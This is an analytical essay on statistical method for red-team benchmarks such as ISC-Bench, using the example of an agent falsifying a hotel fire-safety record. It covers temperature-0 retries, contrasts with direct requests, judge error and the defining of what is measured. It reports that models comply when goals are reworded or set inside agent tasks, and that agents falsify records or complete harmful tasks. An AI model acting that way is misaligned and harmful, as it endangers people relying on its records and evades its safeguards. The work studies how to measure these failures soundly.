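Five successes are stronger evidence than one only if the attempts could have turned out differently, and at temperature 0 they often couldn't. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ISC-Bench, a set of 53 scenarios in which models can produce harmful content while completing professional tasks. Its experiments use temperature 0 unless noted otherwise. Five runs of one of its finished scenarios at that setting may give nearly the same result each time.

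Suppose the model in the hotel scenario gives a 55% probability to the token that begins a made-up date and 45% to the honest alternative. At temperature 0 it makes the false entry every time, so the scenario passes a rule that all 5 attempts must succeed. At temperature 1 the scenario would pass only 5% of the time. Hughes and colleagues saw this pattern when they reran texts at temperature 0, where each text tended to either succeed or fail consistently. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate was 52%, not much higher than the 46% at temperature 1.

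Several studies have measured how similar repeated runs are. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested three models at temperature 0 on 150 tasks that required calling the right software function with the right inputs. They ran each task ten times, and only 0.7 to 2.7% of the tasks changed between success and failure. Larsen tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and compared the verdict on a single response with the verdict from repeated samples at the same temperature. The two matched 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

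The wording can still vary while the outcome stays the same. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0, and found exact matches 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that differences in hardware and batch size barely affect token probabilities near 0 or 1, but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. Output is therefore more likely to vary when two continuations have similar probabilities, which happens many more times in a long agent run than in a single function call.

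Builders can make repeated attempts informative by running the model at the temperature people normally use. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) accepts temperature 0 as a control but advises against relying on it alone when deployed systems sample at random.

Builders can also vary the wording. In the noise audit, Chen, Qian and colleagues also made four harmless changes to each request, such as collapsing extra spaces or adding a neutral label. Average scores barely changed, but different tasks succeeded under different wordings. The typical variation between wordings was 11 to 58 times the variation between reruns. A scenario that works under only one wording may depend on incidental details of phrasing.

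A success rate measured across several wordings describes a family of similar scenarios instead of one fixed text. Four runs of each of five wordings shouldn't count as 20 independent attempts, since runs with the same wording tend to agree. At temperature 0, the 20 runs amount to little more than five independent attempts.

### Rare failures and the case for reporting the rate

A high threshold excludes scenarios that elicit serious failures only rarely, which the at-least-once rule is meant to catch. If the target behavior is falsifying a fire-safety record, a benchmark without these scenarios will make a model look safer than it is.

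Nguyen and colleagues measured how easily testers can miss such failures by sending 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one attempt per request, their strictest automatic judge counted no successes. With 100 attempts per request at temperature 0.8, it counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. The model is small and old, but the result shows that trying each request once can miss every failure that repeated attempts would reveal.

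Kaur explains that a single harmful output should carry the most weight when harm is rare. Suppose an evaluator runs 520 tests to find out whether a model's harm rate is 0.1% or half that. A clean result raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of 1.3, while one harmful output raises the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. Neither is strong evidence, but the harmful output counts for more, and in a test of that size this holds whenever the higher rate is below about 0.13%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, a clean result would be the stronger evidence. A harmful output that evaluators can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of producing it, and no number of clean attempts can rule out that capability.

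Rare failures and consistent ones are useful for different purposes, and a single threshold forces builders to give up one or the other. They can keep both by publishing each scenario's rate, estimated from fresh attempts, together with its interval. The 95% Wilson intervals show how much the number of attempts matters:

| Record | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 4–62% |
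| 5 of 5 | 100% | 57–100% |
| 2 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70–97% |
| 10 of 100 | 10% | 6–17% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83–94% |

After five attempts, the intervals for one success and for five successes still overlap. After twenty, a scenario that works about 10% of the time is clearly different from one that works about 90% of the time. Builders could then use the reliable scenarios to compare models and test fixes, and keep the rare, serious ones in a separate set that users run many more times. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend publishing the records of individual attempts and showing how the failure rate grows with the number of attempts, so that readers can apply the threshold that suits their purpose.

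Twenty attempts at each of 53 scenarios on five models would take 5,300 runs, which may be expensive when each run is a long agent task. Also, when 53 scenarios are tested on one model, two or three of the published 95% intervals can be expected to miss the true rate by chance, and the intervals for the most striking results are the most likely to be wrong.

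## The view that only a comparison with direct requests shows the scenario's effect

A rate of 90% over a hundred attempts doesn't explain why the model misbehaves. If the hotel assistant makes the false fire-alarm entry in 90 of 100 attempts, and does so just as often when someone plainly asks for it, then the missing month and the need to finish the yearly report made no difference. The builders have found that the model falsifies records, which they could also have learned from a one-line request.

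On this view, the quantity to measure is the difference between two per-attempt rates on the same model:

effect of the scenario = p(scenario) − p(direct request)

A *contrast test* estimates this difference by running both conditions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming by AI models, explains that such controls let researchers find out which variable causes a behavior and rule out a null hypothesis, the unremarkable explanation that existing theories would predict. For a red-team scenario, the null hypothesis is that the model would do the same for anyone who asked.

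Wu and colleagues define the failure they study as a model refusing to produce some content when a user asks for it directly, then producing it while completing a task. They use the same comparison to admit scenarios to ISC-Bench, requiring that at least one verification model produce the content within five attempts and that the same model refuse the direct request. They don't say how many times they make the direct request, so a single refusal may be enough.

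### How often a scenario with no effect gets in

Suppose a model writes the false record 30% of the time both in the scenario and when asked directly, so the scenario has no effect. The chance of at least one false record in five attempts at the scenario is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, and the chance that the model refuses one direct request is 70%. A rule that requires both results will therefore admit this ineffective scenario 58% of the time (0.83 × 0.70).

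A rate of 30% is close to the worst case. If the rate in both conditions is p, the chance of such a *false pass* is

(1 − (1 − p)^5) × (1 − p)

A model that rarely misbehaves will usually produce no successes in the scenario, and one that nearly always misbehaves will usually comply with the direct request, so the formula peaks in between, at 58% when p is about 0.30.

If the model must refuse all of five direct requests, the last factor becomes (1 − p)^5. Calling this factor x, the formula is (1 − x) × x. Two numbers that add up to one can't have a product above 1/4, so false passes can't exceed 25%, whatever the model's rate. For the model with a rate of 30%, false passes fall from 58% to 14%.

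Builders can reduce false passes further with more direct requests or with a stricter requirement on the scenario:

| Admission rule | Highest chance of a false pass | Rate at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 5, and 1 direct request refused | 58% | 30% |
| At least 1 success in 5, and 5 direct requests refused | 25% | 13% |
| At least 1 success in 5, and 20 direct requests refused | 8% | 4% |
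| At least 3 successes in 5, and 5 direct requests refused | 3% | 32% |
| At least 4 more successes in 5 scenario attempts than in 5 direct requests | 1% | 50% |

Requiring three successes instead of one reduces false passes more than adding fifteen direct requests does, and it needs no extra runs. However, it excludes scenarios that work only rarely, which supporters of the at-least-once rule want to keep. To include those scenarios and still keep false passes below 5%, builders would need about 35 refusals in a row.

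A single refusal is weak evidence because a model that complies 95% of the time still refuses one request in twenty. At the usual 5% level, one refusal rules out only compliance rates above 95%. After n refusals in a row, the upper bound on the compliance rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45% for five refusals, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 refusals in a row.

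The winner's curse also inflates the contrast between the scenario and the direct request. The useless scenario has a true rate of 30% in both conditions, but when it passes the rule with five direct requests, the builders' records show an average success rate of 36% in the scenario and 0% for the direct request. Builders who run fresh attempts after admission therefore have to repeat the direct request as well as the scenario.

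### Comparing the two rates

Builders can avoid these separate thresholds by comparing the two sets of results directly. Suppose the scenario produces five false entries in five attempts and the direct request produces none in five. If the scenario had no effect, the five false entries would be equally likely to fall on any five of the ten runs. There are C(10, 5) = 252 such sets of five, and only one consists of the five scenario runs, so the chance of this result is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is Fisher's exact test, and 0.004 is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a contrast at least this large if the scenario has no effect.

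Four false entries in the scenario and one for the direct request are weaker evidence than they look. Of the 252 ways to place five false entries among the runs, 25 put four in the scenario and one in the direct requests, and one puts all five in the scenario. The p-value is therefore 26/252, or about 0.10, which most researchers would not accept as evidence of a difference.

The same test shows that the weaker admission rules require little evidence. A scenario can pass with one success in five attempts and one refused direct request. If the scenario had no effect, that success would still fall on a scenario run five times out of six, so the p-value is 0.83. With five refused direct requests, it is 0.50. Even five successes in five attempts give a p-value of 0.17 if the builder sent only one direct request, and reaching 0.05 would take 19 successes in a row. Builders who have ten runs should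 split them evenly between the scenario and direct requests.

With five runs in each condition, a result is significant at the 5% level only if the scenario succeeds at least four more times than the direct request. At most about one in a hundred useless scenarios passes this rule, the last in the table above, but many good ones fail. A scenario with a success rate of 0.9, against 0.05 for the direct request, passes 83% of the time, but one with rates of 0.5 and 0.02 passes only 17% of the time, although most builders would want it. With ten runs in each condition, the second scenario would pass 74% of the time.

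A small p-value doesn't mean a large effect. With about 300 runs in each condition, builders would usually detect that a scenario raises the rate from 40% to 50%, even though the model already falsified the record in 40% of runs without the scenario. A confidence interval for the difference is more informative. If builders combine the Wilson intervals for the two rates in the standard way, falsification in five of five runs with the scenario and none of five without it implies an effect of 39 percentage points or more. With 18 of 20 and 2 of 20, the interval runs from about 52 to 90 points.

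The comparison should use per-attempt rates. Pass@5 hides most of the difference between the two conditions when rates are high and exaggerates it when they are low. For example, per-attempt rates of 0.10 and 0.02 are 8 points apart, but their pass@5 values are 31 points apart.

### What has to match

A difference between the two rates is evidence about the scenario only if nothing else differs that could explain it.

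The direct request must ask for the same action that the scenario is meant to elicit. A model that refuses to forge a building's entire safety certificate might still fill in one missing test date, so its refusal doesn't show whether the hotel scenario changed its behavior. The level of detail matters too, because the scenario's files supply the hotel's name, the type of alarm and the format of earlier entries. If the direct request leaves these out, the model may reply with a vague template that the judge counts as harmless. The scenario will then seem to have caused the harmful behavior, when the model only lacked the details to do the same in response to the direct request. Builders can avoid this by including the missing facts in the request.

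Both conditions have to use the same number of attempts, or at least the same measure. If a builder reports that the scenario succeeded "within five attempts" but sends each direct request once, a model with a 30% rate per attempt in both conditions will score 83% in the scenario and 30% for the direct request, a gap due entirely to the extra attempts. Rewriting the scenario until it works creates a subtler imbalance, because the builder has tried many versions of the scenario but only one of the direct request.

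The sampling settings must also match, but matching them at temperature 0 isn't enough, because that setting can make a small difference in probability look like a complete one. If the token that begins a false entry has a probability of 55% in the scenario and 45% after the direct request, the builder records a false entry in all five scenario runs and in none of the five direct-request runs. The p-value appears to be 0.004, but the ten runs contain only two independent results, and users at temperature 1 would see a difference of ten percentage points.

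Finally, the judge must apply the same criterion in both conditions by looking for the false record in each output. Checking for a refusal after the direct request is not an equivalent test, because a model can apologize and then comply, or ignore the request without refusing.

### How the wording of the direct request inflates the contrast

A crudely worded direct request can make almost any scenario look effective by comparison. Models have learned to refuse requests that sound criminal, so such a request can bring p(direct request) close to zero even for a model that would readily comply if asked in ordinary words.

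Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* that standard single-message safety benchmarks have this fault because most of their requests are extremely explicit. They took harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and had a model rewrite them in five literary or scholarly styles without changing the goal. Across 31 models, the original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time and the rewritten ones about 55% of the time, with a low of 37% for the weakest style and a high of 65% for the strongest. The gap between original and rewritten requests was 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models and over 72 for Moonshot AI's.

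These rewritten requests hide the goal and give the model an analytical task, so they resemble scenarios more than direct requests. The 55% therefore doesn't estimate how often models would comply with a calmly worded request. It does show that a model's refusal of the explicit version is a poor predictor of what it will do when the same goal is worded differently.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, come closer to testing the wording alone. They removed "triggering cues", words and phrases with openly negative or sensitive associations, while keeping the harmful intent and the relevant details. The average attack success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54% for AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and from 10.55% to 79.10% for HarmBench. But their procedure also moved real people and institutions into invented settings, such as the world of a game.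 This may make a model more likely to comply for reasons unrelated to blunt language, so it is uncertain how much of the increase comes from vocabulary alone.

In the hotel example, a blunt direct request might tell the model to falsify a fire-safety record. A neutral one would ask for an entry for the missing month and mention that nobody carried out the test. Suppose the model makes the false entry 60% of the time in the scenario, 2% of the time after the blunt request and 45% of the time after the neutral one. The scenario's effect is then 58 percentage points compared with the blunt request and 15 compared with the neutral one, and the 43-point difference comes from how the direct request is worded. The neutral request is the better match, because the entry isn't described as a falsification in the scenario either.

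Builders can soften the request, but it must still give the model the same damning facts as the scenario. If it doesn't mention that the test never took place, the model may assume that it did and fill in the entry innocently. Counting these innocent entries as harmful would raise the direct request's rate and make the scenario appear to add less than it does.

Builders could reasonably send both the blunt and the neutral request, publish the wording of each, and use the neutral one to decide whether to admit the scenario. Using several neutral wordings is better still, since any one of them may touch on something the model has learned to refuse. These wordings have to differ substantially, because refusals of five near-identical requests are little more informative than refusals of one. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were near-duplicates of others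 in the set.

### The same behaviors in a chat window and a browser

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025), an early paired study, shows how large the contrast can be. In 2024, the team assembled BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful behaviors, each written both as a request to a chatbot and as a request to an agent that operates a web browser, mostly on imitation websites. They kept the meaning of each pair the same and changed only what the browser version needed. With no attack technique in either condition, GPT-4o attempted 12 of the behaviors as a chatbot and 74 as a browser agent.

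Since the chatbot attempted only 12, at least 62 of the 100 behaviors appeared in the browser alone. Random variation could not plausibly explain a gap that large. But the result was far from universal. The drop in refusals between chat and browser was smallest for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1, whose browser agents attempted 11 and 10 behaviors under the same plain requests. The models are now old, so the study is mainly useful as an example of design.

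Kumar and colleagues also tested whether longer inputs or access to tools could explain why agents complied more often than chat models. Because an agent's input is much longer than a chat message, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request. This made only Gemini 1.5 more compliant. Giving the chat models placeholder tools left them about as cautious as before. The team suspects that safety training rarely covers the combination of long inputs and tool use that agents face.

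They also tested each agent on ten harmless tasks, because an agent that can't use the browser will never complete a harmful task and would look safe in a contrast test for that reason alone. They excluded one type of browser agent because it failed this check.

The comparison has some limitations. Some of the chat requests were too vague for an agent to act on, so the browser versions add details, such as a recipient for a message. GPT-4o judged most of the results, and a manual check found both false positives and false negatives, though the team considered them too few to change the conclusion. Some agents apologized and then carried out the harmful task, so a judge that only looked for a refusal would have counted those runs as safe.

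### The same requests with and without a scenario

A more recent study keeps the agent fixed and changes only the text of the request. Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, used 176 requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents with tools. They gave each one to Qwen3.5-9B twice, once as written and once rewritten around a scenario, at temperature 0 and with at most 20 messages per run. They measured three things:

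| Measure | Direct request | In a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: average share of a task's criteria that the agent met | 25.6% | 32.7% |
| Refusal: share of runs with a refusal in any message | 89.2% | 81.2% |
| Unsafe rate: share of runs with an unsafe action at any point | 30.7% | 40.3% |

All three moved toward more harm, but by only 7 to 10 points. This gap is much smaller than GPT-4o's in BrowserART, perhaps partly because the designs differ. Kumar and colleagues compared a chatbot with an agent, whereas here the model had tools and could act in both conditions. The model was also different and much newer.

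Of the 176 runs with direct requests, 157 contained a refusal and 54 contained an unsafe action. Only 19 runs had no refusal, so at least 35 contained both. Separate judge models assessed refusals and unsafe actions, and some of the overlap may be disagreement between them. Still, an admission rule that checks only whether the model refused the direct request would count these runs as clean refusals, even though the agent had apparently done part of the harmful work.

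The strength of the evidence depends on how many requests switched in each direction, which the totals don't show. Unsafe runs rose from 54 to 71 in the scenario, a net change of 17. If 17 requests became unsafe and none became safe, McNemar's test, which counts only the requests that switched, gives a probability below 1 in 100,000 of this happening by chance. At the other extreme, no request was unsafe in both conditions, so 71 became unsafe and 54 became safe. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The truth is probably in between, and builders who run a paired test should publish a table of the switches in each direction to narrow it down.

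The average also hides large differences between kinds of harm. Completion rose by 26 points for requests about drugs, rose by less than half a point for fraud and harassment, and fell slightly for hate. Reporting only the overall increase would suggest that scenarios make this model somewhat more dangerous in general, when they made almost no difference for several kinds of request.

Peng and colleagues used a model to rewrite the requests and told it to make clear how the steps of each task depended on one another. A small agent may complete more of a task because the instructions are clearer, so part of the rise in completion may not come from weaker refusals. A fairer direct request would include the same clarifications without the scenario.

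### When models comply with direct requests as well

Critics of the contrast test object that it throws out scenarios in which the harm is real. If the assistant falsifies a fire-alarm record, the hotel's guests are in the same danger whether or not the model would also have done it on request. Many models do comply with plain requests. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a harm score of 82.2% for Mistral Large 2 on harmful agent tasks requested directly, with no attack. A rule that the model must refuse the direct request would exclude most scenarios for such a model, leaving the benchmark with little to report about the models that most need attention.

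The rule also affects which harms enter the benchmark. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the agent met an average of 51% of the criteria for direct requests about copyright and none for sexual content. Copyright scenarios would therefore fail a refusal requirement more often, and the benchmark would end up consisting of harms that developers have already trained their models to refuse.

Another argument is that the comparison overlooks whether the user wanted a false record. Someone who directly requests one wants it, but the hotel manager in the scenario asked for a safety report and might be appalled to learn that the assistant had made up a test. Even if the model falsifies records 40% of the time in both cases, the scenario shows that it will do so for people who never asked it to, which no number of direct requests could show.

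The contrast is also harder to interpret when the control rate is high. If a model complies with 90% of direct requests, no scenario can add more than 10 points. Peng and colleagues found a similar ceiling in a separate experiment that added scenarios to six existing attack methods. On GuidedBench, a set of harmful requests, the scenarios raised the average success rate by 18.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 5.7 for Ministral 3 8B. Ministral is so weakly protected that most of the attacks already succeeded about 90% of the time without the scenarios, so a small difference on such a model doesn't show that the scenario is weak.

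Defenders of the contrast test can accept most of this. Their claim is about what caused the behavior, and a high rate in both conditions is no evidence that the scenario caused it. They would let builders keep using the hotel scenario to measure how often the model falsifies records at work, as long as nobody claims that the task caused the falsification. The argument about the manager who never asked is a good reason to measure unrequested harm, but that requires a different control, such as the same job with no month missing.

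The comparison also helps a developer decide what to fix. Suppose two models each make the false entry in 40% of attempts at the hotel scenario. If one also complies with 40% of direct requests, it hasn't learned to refuse this kind of falsification reliably, and its developer can start with ordinary refusal training. If the other complies with only 2%, more training on direct requests would achieve little, because the model already refuses nearly all of them. Its developer has to train and test it on tasks where the falsification comes up in the course of the work.

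## The view that the measured quantity and the judge must be settled first

Two models that are each judged to have falsified the fire-alarm record in 40% of attempts are equally unsafe only if both figures count the same thing and the judge is equally accurate on both models' output. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published comparisons of attack success rates often fail one or both conditions.

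They compare the problem to a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. Both figures may be accurate, but they don't show that the new drug is better, because more patients survive two years than three on any drug. Statisticians call the quantity a study is meant to measure its *estimand*, and the number it produces an *estimate*. The two estimates here have different estimands, two-year survival and three-year survival.

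Chouldechova and colleagues therefore say that before anyone compares success rates, the estimands must be comparable (conceptual coherence) and each rate must accurately measure its estimand (measurement validity). Running more attempts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't help with either requirement, because the interval may still surround the wrong quantity or a rate biased by the judge's errors.

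### How retries change the quantity

Their first example is a comparison of two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues, who devised one of them, reported that it succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the older method on 31%. But with their own method, they generated 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and judged the most promising one. With the older method, they generated one response per request. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts at a request has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures don't show which method works better. A fairer test would also give the older method 392 attempts.

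Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 responses to each request at each setting. The success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, the success rate fell for some requests and rose from almost zero to slightly higher for others. Over 49 attempts, those small increases add more requests with at least one success than the decreases remove.

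Retries can also make an elaborate attack look much better than a plain request. Chu and colleagues gave 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per request but tried the plain requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the plain requests succeeded 31% of the time and the best attack 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests 50 times each, at the very high temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success for 83% of them. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the other attacks in Chu and colleagues' study scored below 60%.

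### What an admission rule must state

Applied to scenarios, the argument means that builders should write down five things before running any attempts:

| The rule must state | For example, in the hotel scenario |
|---|---|
| Population: the situations that the scenarios represent | Routine record-keeping in small businesses |
| Unit: what counts as one case | One finished scenario on one model |
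| Aggregation: how several attempts become one result | At least three false entries in five attempts |
| Settings: model version, temperature, tools and limits | The provider's default temperature and at most 50 steps |
| Success criterion: what the output must contain | A date or result for a test that nobody carried out |

The unit being measured is easy to get wrong. Wu and colleagues call their admission rule Pass@5, but their automated builder may revise the scenario after each failed attempt. A scenario that succeeds on the fourth attempt may therefore be a fourth draft that succeeded in its only attempt. The rule measures how often the builder can produce a working scenario within five drafts, which is reasonable to count but differs from the pass@5 of a fixed scenario.

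The same benchmark also uses several success criteria. In its main comparison, GPT-4o scores each response from 1 to 5 and only a 5 counts as a failure, while some later analyses also count a 4. The admission check uses a verdict of safe or unsafe. Each criterion is defensible, but percentages based on different criteria aren't interchangeable.

A precise criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a study could define unsafe behavior as using the word "hibiscus". They also examined ten of Chu and colleagues' requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that complying would clearly break the rules in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, often because the request only asked whether the model *could* do something.

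The choice of population affects comparisons between kinds of harm. If fraud scenarios succeed more often than privacy scenarios, the model may be weaker on fraud, or the builders may have written easier fraud scenarios. The success rates alone don't show which explanation is right unless both sets represent situations that users meet.

### False successes add up

If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless reports, a hotel assistant that never makes a false entry has a 23% chance of at least one false success in five attempts. In 25 attempts, such as five on each of five verification models, the chance is 72%. Under an at-least-once rule, this scenario looks the same as one with a true rate of 5%.

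Requiring three successes in five attempts reduces the chance of a false pass to about 0.1% if the judge's errors are independent, but they may not be. If the assistant always writes that it found no record and gives the date of the next test, a careless judge may mistake that date for an invented one every time. The scenario would then pass with five successes out of five, even though the true rate of harmful behavior is zero.

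Asking the judge again doesn't remove errors caused by the text around a reply. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 600 replies, adding text around each reply but leaving the reply unchanged. One added sentence made Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, change 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". When the team scored the same texts three times, 11.9% of the verdicts were wrong all three times.

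Error rates can also be much higher than 5%. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 responses. HarmBench's own classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Gao's figures imply that the classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. At that rate, a scenario that never elicits harmful behavior has a 58% chance of at least one false success in five attempts.

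The other three judges were small chat models that Gao instructed to grade responses. Two of them rarely flagged harmless responses, but the three caught only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful ones. With the judge that caught 17%, a scenario that works half the time would appear to work less than 10% of the time, and would usually fail a three-in-five rule. Gao didn't tune the grading instructions, and better wording or a larger model might catch more.

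Flagged responses are the hardest ones to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance.

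The team left out every response that the first judge had considered safe, including the obvious refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges are no better than a coin flip in general. But an admission rule depends on flagged responses, so accuracy matters most there. The errors also changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate before the team corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

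Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has an independent 22% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is genuine is about 70% with five flags and more than 90% with ten. Adding more judges helps less, since the team found cases where nearly all the judges agreed and were wrong. For a builder with a few dozen scenarios, reading the flagged outputs is simpler and more reliable.

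### Two judges, two results

Wu and colleagues compared their scenarios with 14 existing attack methods and scored every method with two judges. One of the methods rewrites harmful requests to be more persuasive. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it succeeded about 4% of the time according to GPT-4o and 39% according to Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier. The results for ISC-Bench are averages over three scenarios run as a single chat message:

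| Model and method | GPT-4o | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, persuasion | 4% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ISC-Bench scenarios | 88% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2, persuasion | 7% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, ISC-Bench scenarios | 88% | 88% |

The two judges apply different criteria. With GPT-4o, a response counts only if it gets the top score, which requires it to carry out the harmful instruction fully. A response with prohibited content that doesn't quite do what the user asked gets a 4 and doesn't count. Qwen3Guard judges whether the response is harmful, so it may flag these partial answers. That probably explains much of the gap, but without human labels for the same responses, nobody can tell how much of the gap is error.

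The scenarios come out ahead with either judge, so the ranking is fairly secure, but the size of their advantage depends on the judge. On GPT-5.2, it is 81 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge and 23 with Qwen3Guard. Anyone who reports how much a scenario adds therefore has to name the judge and its criterion.

### Compliance with nothing in it

A model can also agree to a harmful request without providing anything harmful. As Gao recounts, the 2024 benchmark StrongREJECT showed that many attacks with high reported success rates were "empty", producing responses that weren't refusals but had little real content. StrongREJECT therefore grades responses on how specific and convincing they are, and treats one with no specific help as a refusal.

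Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *HarmMetric Eval* that this problem persists. They tested nearly 20 judges and scoring methods on about 3,500 pairs of requests and responses. They counted a response as harmful only if some part of it was unsafe, relevant to the request and useful for achieving its goal. For each request, a method got half credit if it scored four harmful responses above a refusal, a warning and a safe alternative. It got full credit if it also scored them above irrelevant and useless responses.

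The best existing method, a version of ROUGE, averaged 0.823 out of 1. ROUGE is an old measure that counts how many words of a reference answer appear in the response. Among language models given grading instructions, GPT-4o with StrongREJECT's instructions scored highest, at 0.750.

GPT-4o recognized refusals well under all four sets of instructions that the team tried. It was much worse at recognizing empty promises, such as a response that offers a step-by-step guide but never gives one. One set of instructions told it to treat these responses as safe, but it still gave them an average harmfulness score of 0.96 out of 1.

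Another set uses the same 1-to-5 scale as GPT-4o's scoring in ISC-Bench. With this set, GPT-4o consistently gave the empty promises a 5, but it gave an average of only 4.0 to one group of harmful responses that began by refusing and then complied. A cutoff of 5 can therefore count a harmless response as harmful and miss a harmful one. Yang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so these results don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary testing.

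In the hotel scenario, an empty promise would be a message that the record is now complete when the row for the missing month is still blank. A judge that reads only the message would count this as a success. Builders can avoid this mistake by having a program check the row, which is one advantage of scenarios that produce files.

### When the judge favors one condition

In a contrast test, the judge's errors cancel out only if they affect both conditions equally. If a judge catches a share *t* of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, then

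measured rate = t × p + f × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The judge's true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f) are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make the measured rates comparable.

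The same bias can arise between a scenario and a direct request, because their outputs often look different. The scenario may produce a table or a data file, while the direct request produces a chat message with apologies and warnings. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, one added sentence made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts. The judge changed 46% of these verdicts on disinformation but none of the 17 on malware and hacking. Llama Guard 4 also made no errors on malware and hacking in its worst test. The two judges seem most reliable on text that resembles code and least on prose. Other judges barely changed their verdicts, so the bias depends on the builders' choice of judge.

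Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found a similar effect when they used a model to restyle responses. When the responses were turned into stories, the share of unsafe ones that three judges missed rose by 12 to 24 percentage points. Turning the responses into bullet points made all the judges slightly more accurate.

Suppose the hotel assistant makes the false entry 40% of the time in both conditions, so the scenario has no effect. The judge catches 95% of false entries in the finished report but only 75% in chat messages, and it wrongly flags 10% of harmless reports but only 1% of harmless messages. The measured rates are then 44% and 31%, and the scenario seems to raise the rate by 13 points. If the judge read data files poorly, the bias would go the other way and hide a real effect.

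Wu and colleagues reduce this problem in their main comparison by extracting the part of each output that addresses the harmful goal before scoring it. They do the same for existing attacks when a response contains mixed text. But in the admission check, each scenario has its own judge instructions, which list what counts as unsafe for that task. These instructions help a judge detect harm in specialist data that a general judge might miss. However, the threshold may then vary between scenarios, and success rates aren't comparable if one scenario's judge is strict and another's is lenient.

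Grading instructions can greatly change a judge's error rate, even with the same underlying model. When Zhou and colleagues switched GPT-4o-mini to instructions that told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, its error rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. Builders who write instructions for each task should therefore use the same ones for the scenario and the direct request. It also helps to have the tested model answer the direct request in the same format as the scenario's output.

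### When a rough check is enough

Builders can reply that an admission rule only has to filter out bad scenarios, and that an imperfect judge can do this. Chouldechova and colleagues accept part of this argument. They exempt red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is to find examples of bad behavior without measuring how common it is.

A rough judge can also work well as a filter. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate scenarios elicit the target behavior half the time and the other 80 never do. The judge flags 80% of false entries and 5% of harmless reports. If builders admit a scenario when the judge flags at least three of five runs, they will admit about seven good scenarios and 0.1 bad ones on average. With a perfect judge, they would admit an average of ten good ones.

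This works only if the errors are scattered across the candidates. If the judge wrongly flags outputs from ten of the 80 bad candidates as harmful 90% of the time, nearly all ten will be admitted, and they will outnumber the good ones. Reading three flagged outputs from each admitted scenario, about 50 in total, would expose them.

A judge that is good enough to select scenarios may still be too inaccurate to compare models or measure a contrast. For those purposes, builders need to label some outputs by hand in each condition, estimate *t* and *f* separately, and solve the formula above for the true rate:

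p = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

In the hotel example, this correction turns the measured 44% and 31% back into 40% for both. But its accuracy depends on the labels. If a builder checks 50 harmless outputs and finds that the judge wrongly flagged five, the 95% Wilson interval for *f* runs from 4% to 21%, so a difference of a few percentage points would still be uncertain.

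## Whether success on several models is stronger evidence than success on one

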